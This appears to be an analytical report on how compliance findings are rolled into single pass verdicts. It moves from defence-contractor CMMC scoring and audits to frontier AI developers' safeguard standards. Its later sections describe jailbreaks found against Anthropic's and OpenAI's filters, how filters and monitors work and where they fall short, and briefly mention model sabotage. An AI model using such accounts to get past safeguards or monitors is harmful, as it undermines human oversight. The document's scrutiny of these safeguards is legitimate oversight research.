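A company with unmet requirements can hold a "conditional" status for 180 days while it meets them. The department's slides give 88 as the minimum passing score, which is 80% of 110, but eCFR lists other conditions besides the score. Each unmet requirement must be worth no more than one point, except that encryption may remain unmet at three points if the company encrypts with an unvalidated product. Six named requirements must be met whatever their point value, including the security plan, the escorting of visitors and the control of information on public websites.

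A company may lose 110 − 88 = 22 points, so it can leave 22 one-point requirements unmet, or 19 if it also has the three-point encryption gap. Five of the 51 one-point requirements are on the list of six, so the company can choose its 22 from the other 46. Those 46 include 11 of the 22 access-control requirements, among them 3.1.3 and 3.1.7. A company could leave all 11 unmet and still have room for 11 one-point gaps elsewhere.

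A company with a single unmet requirement worth five points has met 109 of 110 requirements and scores 105, but it cannot get even a conditional status, while the company with 22 gaps and 88 points can. The department evidently cares more about which requirements are missing than about how many, which is defensible if the weights are roughly right. As a result, a company with a higher score may have a worse status. Partial credit doesn't help with status either. A company that has multi-factor authentication only for administrators and remote users loses just three points, but that gap is still too large to leave open under a conditional status.

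Unlike an ordinary pass, the conditional status shows by its name that something is missing, though not what. The status expires if the company fails to close its gaps in time, but after a self-assessment, the company itself checks that it has closed them.

### The programme after July 2026

The first phase of CMMC, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. A second phase, due a year later, would have made certification by outside assessors a normal condition for many contracts, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites high compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens as the reason, and announces a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Companies' contractual duty to protect the information did not change.

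The programme is now "paused in Phase 1", according to the Department of War, and may require only self-assessments. At Level 2, a company assesses itself every three years and a senior official affirms each year that it still complies. The government also carries out some assessments, but the certification programme currently produces mostly self-declarations.

The review drew more than 1,100 submissions, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which summarises a report by DefenseScoop. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted a more dynamic programme with less emphasis on assessments at a single point in time. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term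 steps. The options listed in *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, include clearer guidance for assessors, different deadlines for fixing gaps, and a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had approved none of these options at the end of October.

The complaints about cost are relevant to any scheme that would check AI safeguards one at a time, because a natural objection is that producing so many findings must be expensive. The evidence is mixed. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If those figures are right, most of the cost remains even without an outside assessor. This is consistent with Hive Systems' account of the responses to the review, in which companies often mentioned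 software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection, and some also mentioned assessors' fees. Much of the burden thus seems to come from having the safeguards and documenting them. None of these sources gives a separate figure for the cost of splitting the requirements.

Without outside checks, the score depends on how well and how honestly a company applies the formula to itself. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score far above the one a consultant later found. MeriTalk describes a survey of 302 defence contractors in which the average reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. A company that sells compliance services commissioned the survey, and it benefits when contractors doubt their scores. Compliance may also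 have improved even as confidence fell, since contractors who understand a strict rule better may see more ways they could have misapplied it. Still, a third of those who submitted a score were not very confident in it, so a precise number between −203 and 110 may rest on unreliable findings.

### Four parts out of five, under four rules

An aggregation rule affects how companies behave as well as what the reader learns. CMMC uses a different rule at each level. At Level 1, a company must meet all 15 basic requirements and may leave none open. Level 2 uses the weighted score. Level 3, for the most sensitive work, adds 24 requirements worth one point each. Conditional status at Level 3 requires 80% of the points, which is 19.2, so a company needs 20 and may have up to four gaps, provided none is among the seven requirements that the regulation does not allow to be left open.

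The five statements of 3.1.3 can be used to compare scoring rules in their simplest form. Suppose all five count equally and a company meets four. In one case, it has every definition but enforces nothing. In the other, it enforces its rules and lacks only a written policy.

| Aggregation rule | Only enforcement is missing | Only the written policy is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All required | Fail | Fail |
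| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Weakest part | 0 | 0 |
| Published profile | (a) to (d) in place, (e) missing | (b) to (e) in place, (a) missing |

Most people would trust the second company with their drawings sooner than the first. Only the profile lets them do so.

Under the **all-required rule**, a company gets credit only when every part is in place. If a requirement has five parts, the company gains nothing for the first four and gets full credit on completing the fifth. This suits parts that are of little use alone, like a list of approved destinations that nobody enforces. It is a poor incentive when each part reduces the risk by itself and the company can't complete the last one. Schellman's *CMMC RFI Response* (2026) asks the task force to keep the programme but cut "the all-or-nothing cliff". Schellman is an assessment firm and earns money from certification, but its complaint fairly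 describes how the rule affects a company with four of the five parts in place.

**Averaging** gives equal credit for each part met, so a company with a limited budget will start with the cheapest. Under 3.1.3, the four definitions need little more than staff time, while enforcement may need new network equipment. A developer scored this way on the 2023 commitment on model weights could reach 67% without a programme to detect insider threats. Unequal weights reduce the problem. If enforcement counts five times as much as each definition, the company that enforces nothing drops to 4/9, or 44%, and the company without a written policy rises to 8/9, or 89%. But the score then depends on how well somebody chooses the weights.

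The **weakest-part rule** scores a requirement by its lowest-scoring part. When a part can only be present or absent, it gives the same result as the all-required rule, with a zero instead of a "fail". The two rules differ when assessors grade each part. If one company's grades are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, and another's are all 80, both average 80, but their weakest-part scores are 0 and 80. The rule rewards improving the worst part, which makes sense when an attacker will look for the weakest safeguard. It is too harsh where a strong safeguard can compensate for a weak one, and a company with two parts at zero gets no credit for fixing only one of them.

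With a published profile, the reward depends on who reads it. A customer who cares about enforcement can demand that part, and a company can show progress on any part without finishing them all. The assessor has usually already done the work needed for a profile. Under the CMMC rule, the assessor must record why the evidence fails for each unmet statement, and after an outside or government assessment, the findings report goes to both the company and the department. The certificate shows the status. Publishing a fuller profile would therefore mostly mean releasing existing records.

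There are good reasons not to release the full profile. A public list of a company's missing security measures is useful to the people those measures are meant to stop, and a company that expects publication may be less candid with its assessor. Sharing the profile only with customers under a duty of confidentiality would avoid much of this, but everyone else would see only the status. Another compromise is to name a missing part in general terms, such as "detection of insider threats: not in place", and withhold the technical findings behind it. An attacker would still learn something from this, but far less than from the assessor's notes.

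A profile also takes more work to read. A purchasing office with 300 suppliers would receive 96,000 findings on the NIST requirements alone, and it would soon invent its own scoring rule. Outsiders who grade AI companies face the same pressure to combine findings into an overall grade. If they publish the findings next to the grade, a reader who disagrees with the weights can at least use different ones.

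## What was found when organisations that had claimed or earned a pass were checked again?

Measuring how often a pass hides a missing safeguard requires rechecking the individual safeguards and comparing the results with the original verdict. Few published cases allow that comparison. The best come from US defence contracting and the payment card industry, but even in these it is often hard to tell whether a gap arose from bundled requirements, false reporting, a difference in what the two checks covered, or a safeguard that lapsed after the first check.

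### MORSECORP: from 104 to −142

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Defense Department that it scored 104 out of 110 on the NIST requirements. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the reported figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted these facts when it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of false claims for payment, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

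According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), the company's own head of security brought the lawsuit. The head of security alleged that senior executives ignored repeated warnings before hiring the consultant, whose report found the company out of compliance with 78% of the required controls.

A company that satisfies two-thirds of NIST's 320 statements can still score around −200, so MORSECORP's score of −142 does not mean it had almost no security. The Department of Justice states only that MORSECORP had not "fully implemented" all the controls. Part of the 246-point difference may therefore come from bundling, if the company gave itself credit for partly met requirements and the consultant did not.

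Bundling probably does not explain all of it. MORSECORP admitted that its gaps between January 2018 and February 2023 included controls worth five points and others worth three. One gap of each kind would normally deduct eight points, but a score of 104 reflects a deduction of only six. A later lapse in the controls is not a good explanation either, since the admitted gaps go back three years before the company reported its score. Until the month it reported that score, the company also lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, which assessors now need before they can give a score.

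From July 2022 the case looks like false reporting, because MORSECORP knew of the lower score and left the higher one in place for eleven months. Crowell & Moring point out that no rule expressly required the company to update its score after a consultant's review, but they warn contractors not to ignore such a difference. It is less clear whether anyone at the company knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The government alleged that the company knew it was not complying when it claimed payment, but the admitted facts do not include how it arrived at that score.

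### Nine contractors, examined part by part

An insider exposed MORSECORP, whereas auditors chose the contractors examined in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). They selected 26 from a list of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They then excluded 17, mostly because a contract had expired or the contractor held no sensitive defence information on its own systems, and added one from an earlier audit. One of the resulting ten used government equipment, so the auditors tested the safeguards of the other nine.

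All nine organisations had deficiencies. Seven did not enforce multi-factor authentication, six did not fix known vulnerabilities in time, and six did not protect information on removable media such as USB sticks. Three did not produce and review reports of activity on their systems, and three gave users more access than their duties required.

Many of these contractors had part of the safeguard. At first, two of the nine had no multi-factor authentication and the other seven had it on only some workstations. One of those seven reported in February 2019 that it had reached 95% of its machines. Two contractors did not scan their networks for vulnerabilities, six scanned but missed their own deadlines for fixing what they found, and only one did both properly. Any of the six could truthfully have said that it had a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but at one of them, 432 of the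 638 vulnerabilities from a July scan were still there in September, including 37 critical ones. Another had not installed a fix available since 2011.

However, there was no earlier verdict on whether these contractors complied. They had accepted a clause that required the NIST controls, but the contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance. The audit mostly does not show whether a missing safeguard had lapsed or had never existed. Some findings may not show that a contractor breached that clause. The auditors criticised seven contractors for short passwords, although NIST sets no minimum length and the department's 15-character rule did not apply to contractors.

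Later audits found similar gaps. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits from 2018 to 2023, which covered 29 contractors. Four audits found vulnerabilities that contractors had not identified or fixed in time, and four found missing multi-factor authentication or weak passwords. Twenty-four of the auditors' recommendations were still open in October 2023, some after four years. The summary also covers five contractors under investigation for fraud, all of which had failed to identify or fix vulnerabilities in time.

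These figures cannot give a failure rate. The summary counts audits in which a weakness appeared, not contractors that had it, and the auditors tested only requirements they considered especially critical. The five fraud cases involved contractors already under suspicion.

### Who checked the assessors?

To certify defence contractors, a firm must meet 12 requirements. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit that authorises these firms under a contract with the Department of Defense (DoD), checks ten of the requirements, and the department checks the other two. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. It found that officials had ensured that the firms met ten of the 12 requirements, but had not ensured that they met the other two.

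Both of those requirements were compound. One required a firm to sign an agreement and a code of professional conduct, and the Cyber AB had no signed copies for two firms. Its chief executive thought the documents might have been lost in a move to a new computer system. The other required a firm to have a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, who oversees the assessment team's work. The Cyber AB had adequately verified only the assessor's position at four firms, only the lead's at a fifth, and neither at the other six, but the authorisation looked the same for all 11.

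The weak verification meant asking for a business e-mail address and checking that it matched the firm's usual format, but a person who had left the firm could still have such an address. The Cyber AB had also not confirmed that the quality control leads at four firms were certified. It did not believe the leads needed technical skills, and the department had told it about the certification requirement only verbally.

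The audit shows that the passes were unsupported, but they may not have been false, because all 11 firms may have employed both people. Poor verification was probably common, though. The DoD Office of Inspector General calls its sample nonstatistical, but the auditors chose the 11 firms with random numbers. If the Cyber AB had properly verified at least a quarter of the 48 firms, the chance of a random sample of 11 including none of the properly verified ones would have been less than 3%.

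The same audit contains the clearest example of bundling. One of the 12 requirements is that a candidate firm must itself pass an assessment against the 110 NIST requirements, which the department's own assessors carry out. The auditors watched three of these assessments. They agreed with every verdict except two, both on a requirement to disable inactive user and group accounts after a defined period. (Several people share the login to a group account.)

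| | What the firm did | What was missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | Regularly disabled unused accounts | A defined period | Met |
| Second firm | Disabled user accounts after 90 days | Any process for group accounts | Met |

The assessors knew about both gaps and decided that the firms had met the intent of the requirement. The first firm had only two employees, so it would probably never need to disable an account. In the second case, the assessors had long treated group accounts as prohibited, although the auditors found no rule against them. One unmet requirement was enough to fail a candidate, so on the auditors' reading both firms should have failed.

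The assessors' agency later conceded the first case. It disputed the second, saying that the firm's cloud service did not allow group accounts, but it gave the auditors no documents to confirm this. If the agency is right, that part did not apply to the firm and the pass was correct.

Nobody in this episode seems to have been dishonest, and it would have been harsh to fail a two-person firm for not writing down a number of days. But the assessors could have excused something important in the same way, even though the programme already splits its requirements.

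The auditors wanted the agency to retest this requirement at every authorised firm, but the agency offered to review a quarter of the assessments from the previous two years. The Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms by December 2025, according to Mondaq. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that some of the audit's recommendations were still open in January.

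### Breached companies and the payment card standard

Verizon, the telecommunications company, assesses businesses against the payment card standard and investigates thefts of card data. Its *2017 Payment Security Report* covers nearly 300 breaches that Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016. None of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time.

According to Vijayan (2015), the council that runs the standard holds that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so a breached company could not have been compliant. This comes close to making it true by definition that compliance prevents breaches, and no breach could count as evidence against the claim.

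Verizon's finding is at least based on observation, and it is too lopsided to be chance. At Verizon's interim checks, which take place some months before a company's annual assessment, 11% of companies were fully compliant in 2012 and 55% in 2016. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and breached companies were otherwise like those at the interim checks, at least 30 or so of the 300 breached companies should have been compliant.

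But the two groups probably differ in other ways. A company that arranges an interim check may be more careful than average, and careless management can cause both missing controls and breaches. The examinations also differ, because an investigator who knows that an intruder got in has good reason to keep looking until they find something, whereas a routine assessment typically lasts a week or two.

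Under the all-required rule, "not fully compliant" may mean only one minor gap, and it does not show that the missing control let the intruder in. Results for individual requirements are more useful. Of the companies that Verizon assessed after a breach, 80% did not comply with the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of those at interim checks in 2016. eWeek reported that only 8.4% of breached organisations in a later edition of Verizon's report met the requirement to track and monitor access. A lack of monitoring can give an intruder more time, though it does not let anyone in. Verizon found lower compliance among breached organisations on ten of the 12 main requirements.

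The finding also doesn't show that assessors were wrong to pass these companies. After its assessment, a company may have added a branch or a Wi-Fi router and exposed a network that used to be separate. Such lapses seem to be common. In 2015 Verizon reported that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. An intruder may also have used a system outside the assessor's sample. A pass applies only to "the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked", according to a Verizon report that Digital Transactions quotes.

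Verizon treats failed interim checks mainly as evidence that controls have lapsed. That is reasonable, since nearly all the companies in its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) had passed an earlier assessment. But an interim check cannot distinguish a control that has stopped working from one that the previous assessor overlooked. It is also unclear how many of the 300 breached companies had ever passed. The cause of the gap is therefore unknown for most of them.

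The interim checks also show how much a single verdict can leave out:

| At interim checks | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies fully compliant | 55.4% | 14.3% |
| Controls missing, average over all companies | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Controls missing, average over companies that failed | 13.0% | about 5% |

The last figure for 2023 follows from the two above it. The share of fully compliant companies fell by about three-quarters, but the average company had slightly more of its controls in place. More companies had gaps, but the gaps were smaller, so the first row alone would give the false impression that card security had collapsed. The 2023 figures need some caution because the percentages for the 12 requirements are all consistent with a sample of just 63 companies. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted many companies that year.

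### The Delve allegations

The most prominent recent case concerns Delve, a startup that automates compliance work. In March 2026 anonymous whistleblowers calling themselves DeepDelver accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, an international security standard. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the whistleblowers are former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet. They claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

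Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reported. Templates could explain a lot of repeated wording but not invented evidence, though the public has mainly the word of anonymous accusers that any evidence was invented. The case is therefore much less well documented than that of MORSECORP, which admitted the central facts.

If the allegations are true, the main cause was false reporting. But DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, also accused the company of skipping major requirements while telling clients they were 100% compliant. A client could therefore have had only some of the safeguards but a report covering all of them, without knowing that anything was missing. Honest but formulaic reports can have a similar effect. A month before the scandal, the Journal of Accountancy warned that a poor SOC 2 report can leave a company unaware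 of its own gaps.

### Which passes get a second look?

The MORSECORP case came to light because an employee sued, the Delve allegations because of a leak, and Verizon's 300 cases because criminals had stolen card data. Hardly anyone reinvestigates a certificate that has caused no trouble. These cases show that an organisation can report a high score or hold a clean report while important safeguards are missing, but not how often this happens. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by rechecking plants whether or not anyone suspected them.

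The Inspector General's audits of contractors and assessment firms come closest to that, because the auditors chose most of their subjects without waiting for a complaint. Their samples were small, and only the three assessments they watched allow a direct comparison of first and second verdicts. Those three involved 330 verdicts on individual requirements. The auditors disputed two, and the agency conceded one of these, an error rate of well under 1%. But a single unmet requirement should fail a firm, so the overall result was wrong for one of the three firms, and perhaps for two.

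## What do frontier AI developers mean when they say a safeguard standard has been met?

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own safeguard standards, and their executives decide whether the company has met them, whereas defence contractors and card processors have to meet standards that someone else wrote. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the fullest public account of a developer's decision that it has met its own standard. It contains the text of the standard, the measures Anthropic matched to each criterion, and several admissions about unfinished work.

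### Two outcomes, eleven criteria

The standard comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks. It has two halves, a deployment standard that covers misuse of the model and a security standard that covers theft of its weights. Each half starts with an outcome. For deployment, Anthropic evaluates whether its measures make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". For security, the measures should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

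Anthropic has to satisfy all seven criteria under the first outcome and all four under the second, which resembles the all-required rule, but many of the criteria leave the pass mark to judgement. For example, red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. According to a footnote, this criterion sets no number of hours, level of access or pass mark. Anthropic says the right threshold depends on other safeguards, such as how fast the company can respond to a successful attack.

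Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision based on a written report. They share their decision with the board and an outside trust before going ahead, and they must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic generally asks outside experts for comments but doesn't need their agreement. It also commits to a roughly annual outside review, which covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. "ASL-3 met" is therefore a self-declaration. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections and applied them as a precaution, so the declaration isn't a finding that the model is dangerous.

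### Nine deployment measures in nineteen places

The ASL-3 report has a table that matches measures to the seven deployment criteria. The middle column below summarises what each criterion demands.

| Criterion | What Anthropic must do | Measures listed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map how someone could misuse the system | Consultation with experts |
| Defence in depth | Build layers that each catch what earlier ones missed | Real-time filters, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
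| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are unlikely to succeed consistently | Tests during research, tests before release, bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix breaches promptly | Rapid response to jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and define a review process | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
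| Trusted users | Set criteria for reduced safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance | Access controls |
| Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' systems will meet the other criteria | Filters, access controls, bug bounty, threat intelligence, offline monitoring, rapid response |

The real-time filters are language models that scan users' messages and Claude's responses and block dangerous material. Offline monitors check conversations for harmful content afterwards. The bug bounty pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards. Threat intelligence firms search forums and black markets for jailbreaks already circulating.

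Nine different measures fill 19 places in the table, and the bug bounty fills four of those places. One programme can reasonably serve several purposes. The bounty is a form of red-teaming, for example, and it also gives Anthropic regular information about how well the filters work. It is less convincing as defence in depth, because it helps Anthropic repair the layers that catch misuse but doesn't catch any itself. The same is true of threat intelligence, so the filters and the offline monitors are the only layers in the defence-in-depth row that catch misuse, and the monitors cannot intervene right away. Anthropic also counts its older protections, including Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, so the system does have further layers. But those protections already included a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, so not every entry in the table is wholly new.

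How often a measure appears is also a poor guide to its importance. Removing the bug bounty would still leave every criterion with at least one measure, but removing rapid response or access controls, which appear only twice each, would leave one criterion with none.

Two of the criteria have more than one part, and the report clearly supports only one part of each. On monitoring, Anthropic lists three ways of gathering evidence but does not state which results would show that the risk had become unacceptable. It may have set such limits in a companion report, where it discusses how it will keep checking that the deployment safeguards are sufficient. On trusted users, Anthropic explains that it can exempt vetted organisations from some filters, and concludes that this meets the goal of "establishing criteria" for access, which is the first part of the requirement. The second part is to demonstrate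 that the remaining controls give equivalent assurance. Anthropic describes those controls, which include continued monitoring and a right to switch the filters back on, but doesn't argue that they are equivalent.

### Filters for one kind of weapon out of four

Anthropic's threshold for these protections concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a footnote to the report, Anthropic discloses that the filters at first covered only biological weapons, although it was considering some of the others. Anthropic nevertheless concludes in the report that it is robust to misuse of the model's capabilities across all four categories.

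This conclusion could still be right. No criterion requires a filter for each kind of weapon, and Claude's refusal training is not limited to biology. Biological weapons may also account for most of the danger, and OpenAI likewise prioritizes them over chemical weapons because they could do more harm. But Anthropic describes the filters as central to its deployment protections, and it did not have them in place for three of the four kinds of weapon when it activated the standard.

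The filters are the same in third-party environments, where another company runs the model on its own systems. Offline monitoring and rapid response operate there too, but with "some technical implementation differences", which the report doesn't describe. These differences could be trivial, or they could mean that Anthropic sees less of the traffic. The criterion only requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the other six criteria in these environments, so a difference does not by itself mean that Anthropic failed the criterion.

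It is also hard to say what evidence would show that Anthropic had failed the deployment standard. According to *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch, the research group FAR AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. This seems to weaken a claim of robustness to persistent attempts, but the standard tolerates some breaches if Anthropic finds and fixes them promptly. The company had already disclosed that its own testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified fixes. The standard has no pass mark to settle whether the FAR AI result proves failure, as a critic could argue, or shows the system working as planned, as Anthropic could argue.

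### Security controls, exceptions and plans to audit

For the security standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls and describes some of them. Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit would make them hard to steal before anyone noticed. Anthropic calls this control preliminary and expects the limits to become low enough over time, which implies that they weren't in May 2025. A checklist with an entry for "bandwidth controls" would probably still have marked the control as present.

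One item in the standard is numerical. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or "security-adjacent" work, and it reported 5.2%. This is much easier to check than "highly protected", but 5.2% is so close to the lower end that whether it falls within the range depends on who counts as "security-adjacent". In a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three would bring the figure below 5%.

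Most of the other items are looser. The standard lists 17 measures for access controls, secure development and monitoring, but Anthropic only expects "a combination" of those in each group. No single measure is required, as with the points of focus in a SOC 2 report. One of the 17 is endpoint patching, which means updating laptops and other devices promptly. The report never mentions it outside the quoted text of the standard. Anthropic very probably does update its devices, and it notes that its table leaves out some controls. But slow patching was one of the most common weaknesses at the defence contractors that auditors tested, and the wording of the standard does not require a company to show that it patches promptly.

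The term in Anthropic's policy is "binary authorization", but the report's appendix, which Anthropic presents as a full quotation of the policy, has "binary allowlisting" instead. Allowlisting, which lets a device run only approved programs, is also the measure Anthropic reports having. The two terms are close in meaning and the difference is probably an editing slip, but an assessor would need to know which one applied.

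To meet the audit criterion, Anthropic must develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. Under the policy, these plans should include checking whether a sample of the controls works in operation. In the report, Anthropic describes earlier outside audits of its initial design for the ASL-3 controls, which led to important suggestions. It also lists certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2, but doesn't state whether the auditors tested the new controls. It plans to review the effectiveness of those controls in the future. Anthropic could therefore satisfy the criterion before any outsider had tested whether the new controls worked in use.

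Anthropic also discloses in the report that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception might be an old laptop that cannot run the approved software or a way around two-party control. Anthropic gives neither the number of exceptions nor their severity. A defence contractor would at least have to describe its enduring exceptions in its security plan.

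### Which employees count as attackers?

Anthropic changed the scope of the security standard in the same month it activated the protections. The policy's list of attackers in scope includes "internal employees". Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log, version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This leaves in scope only employees who have no such access and cannot request it.

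On its policy page, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision". In the change log, it argues that the weapons threat that led to ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from stolen weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic concludes that these employees do not significantly affect the risk. For its other threshold, AI that automates AI research, the company worries mainly about the model sabotaging work from inside rather than about stolen weights.

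The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the small number of employees is a weaker argument, because one person could post the weights online and give an unguarded model to anyone with the computers to run it. The argument also addresses whether insider theft would add much to the total risk, not whether the weights are protected from insiders. A reader, such as a government official who remembers the company's 2023 promise to invest in insider threat safeguards, would expect a security standard to provide that protection.

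Anthropic may well be better protected than the standard requires. Two-party control prevents any one employee from getting access alone, so it guards against the people whom the footnote excludes. But if Anthropic dropped that control, the exclusion would make it harder to argue that the company no longer met its standard.

### What would "ASL-3 met" have told the reader?

Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 did not cover all four kinds of weapon, the ASL-3 standard did not cover the employees closest to the weights, and the security controls had open exceptions. If Anthropic had published only the sentence "Claude Opus 4 meets the ASL-3 standard," readers would have learned that two executives considered the company robust to misuse and well protected against theft, but many would have wrongly assumed that there were no such gaps.

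Anthropic deserves credit for its openness. Apart from the FAR AI jailbreak, the limits described above come from its own documents, and it also warned that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A developer that published less would have given critics less evidence and might have looked safer. Still, some of the disclosures are easy to miss. The restriction to biological weapons is in a footnote, and the table that matches measures to criteria lists the filters without mentioning the restriction. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes it from the company's shorter announcement, so it did reach people who never opened the full report.

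A short verdict could have included the most important limits. It could have read, "The ASL-3 standard is met. Real-time filters cover only biological weapons. Employees who can obtain access to the weights are out of scope. Some exceptions to security controls remain open." Anthropic has already published these facts, so the verdict would reveal nothing new to an attacker, and an official could read it in ten seconds.

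### From a list of safeguards to an outcome, and then to a risk report

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified particular safeguards for ASL-3. The second, from October 2024, replaced them with the present outcomes and criteria. In the change log, Anthropic describes the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it can adapt its safeguards as it learns more about the risks. For example, requiring an outcome leaves room for the bandwidth limits, which Anthropic describes as more experimental than its other controls, many of which follow established practice.

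Critics saw the risk that a company might quietly do less. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post about the 2024 version, a commenter thought it unlikely that Anthropic would keep its original security commitments and asked whether they had changed. A reply compared the two standards and pointed out that the original policy had promised a more comprehensive list of what the company had implemented.

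When a policy lists its safeguards, a company that wants to drop one has to change the policy publicly or break it. If the policy requires only an outcome, such as robustness, the company can drop a safeguard and judge that it still meets the requirement. Readers can compare the measures in Anthropic's reports from year to year, but Anthropic warns in the 2025 report that it may change them, so the report describes current practice without committing the company to it.

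Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The 2025 version had a chapter on assessing safeguards that ended in a decision on whether Anthropic had met the required standard. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such chapter. The main chapters now cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, governance, and regular risk reports with rules for external review, and the safety levels have moved to an appendix. Version 3.4, from July, has the same structure.

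The risk reports may preserve more detail than a level did. One that Anthropic has since published has separate headings for the filters, offline monitoring, access controls, the bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response and the security of the weights. It also lists what has changed since the previous report, which would make a dropped safeguard easier to spot. But the report then combines everything into an overall assessment of risk, and a journalist or official with little time may read only that. The problem of the single verdict therefore remains, although the details behind it are in the same report.

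### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their standards

OpenAI also defines its standard by an outcome. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

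For safeguards against misuse, OpenAI gives examples and warns that they are not a definitive checklist. For security, it comes closer to a checklist, with 16 practices that it "will require" for High models. Many of these bundle several requirements, such as one that combines limited access, regular reviews and strong multi-factor authentication. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not specify which attackers its security should withstand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, recommends that it do so and cites Anthropic's policy as the model.

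OpenAI's outcome leaves as much room for judgement as Anthropic's. In February 2026 OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers spent 1,375 hours on earlier models and found six complete universal jailbreaks of one of OpenAI's main filters. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still found that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that its monitoring could still catch the people who use them. That may be true, but "sufficiently" does not specify how many working jailbreaks would have been too many.

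The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework rely on a similar judgement for deployment. Before general release, a governance body inside the company must find that the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) is adequate. For security, the framework recommends levels from the research organisation RAND's scale, which ranks protection by the strength of the attacker it should stop. A RAND level is more specific about the threat than "sufficiently minimize", but it is still one label for many measures.

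### One condition or two? The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

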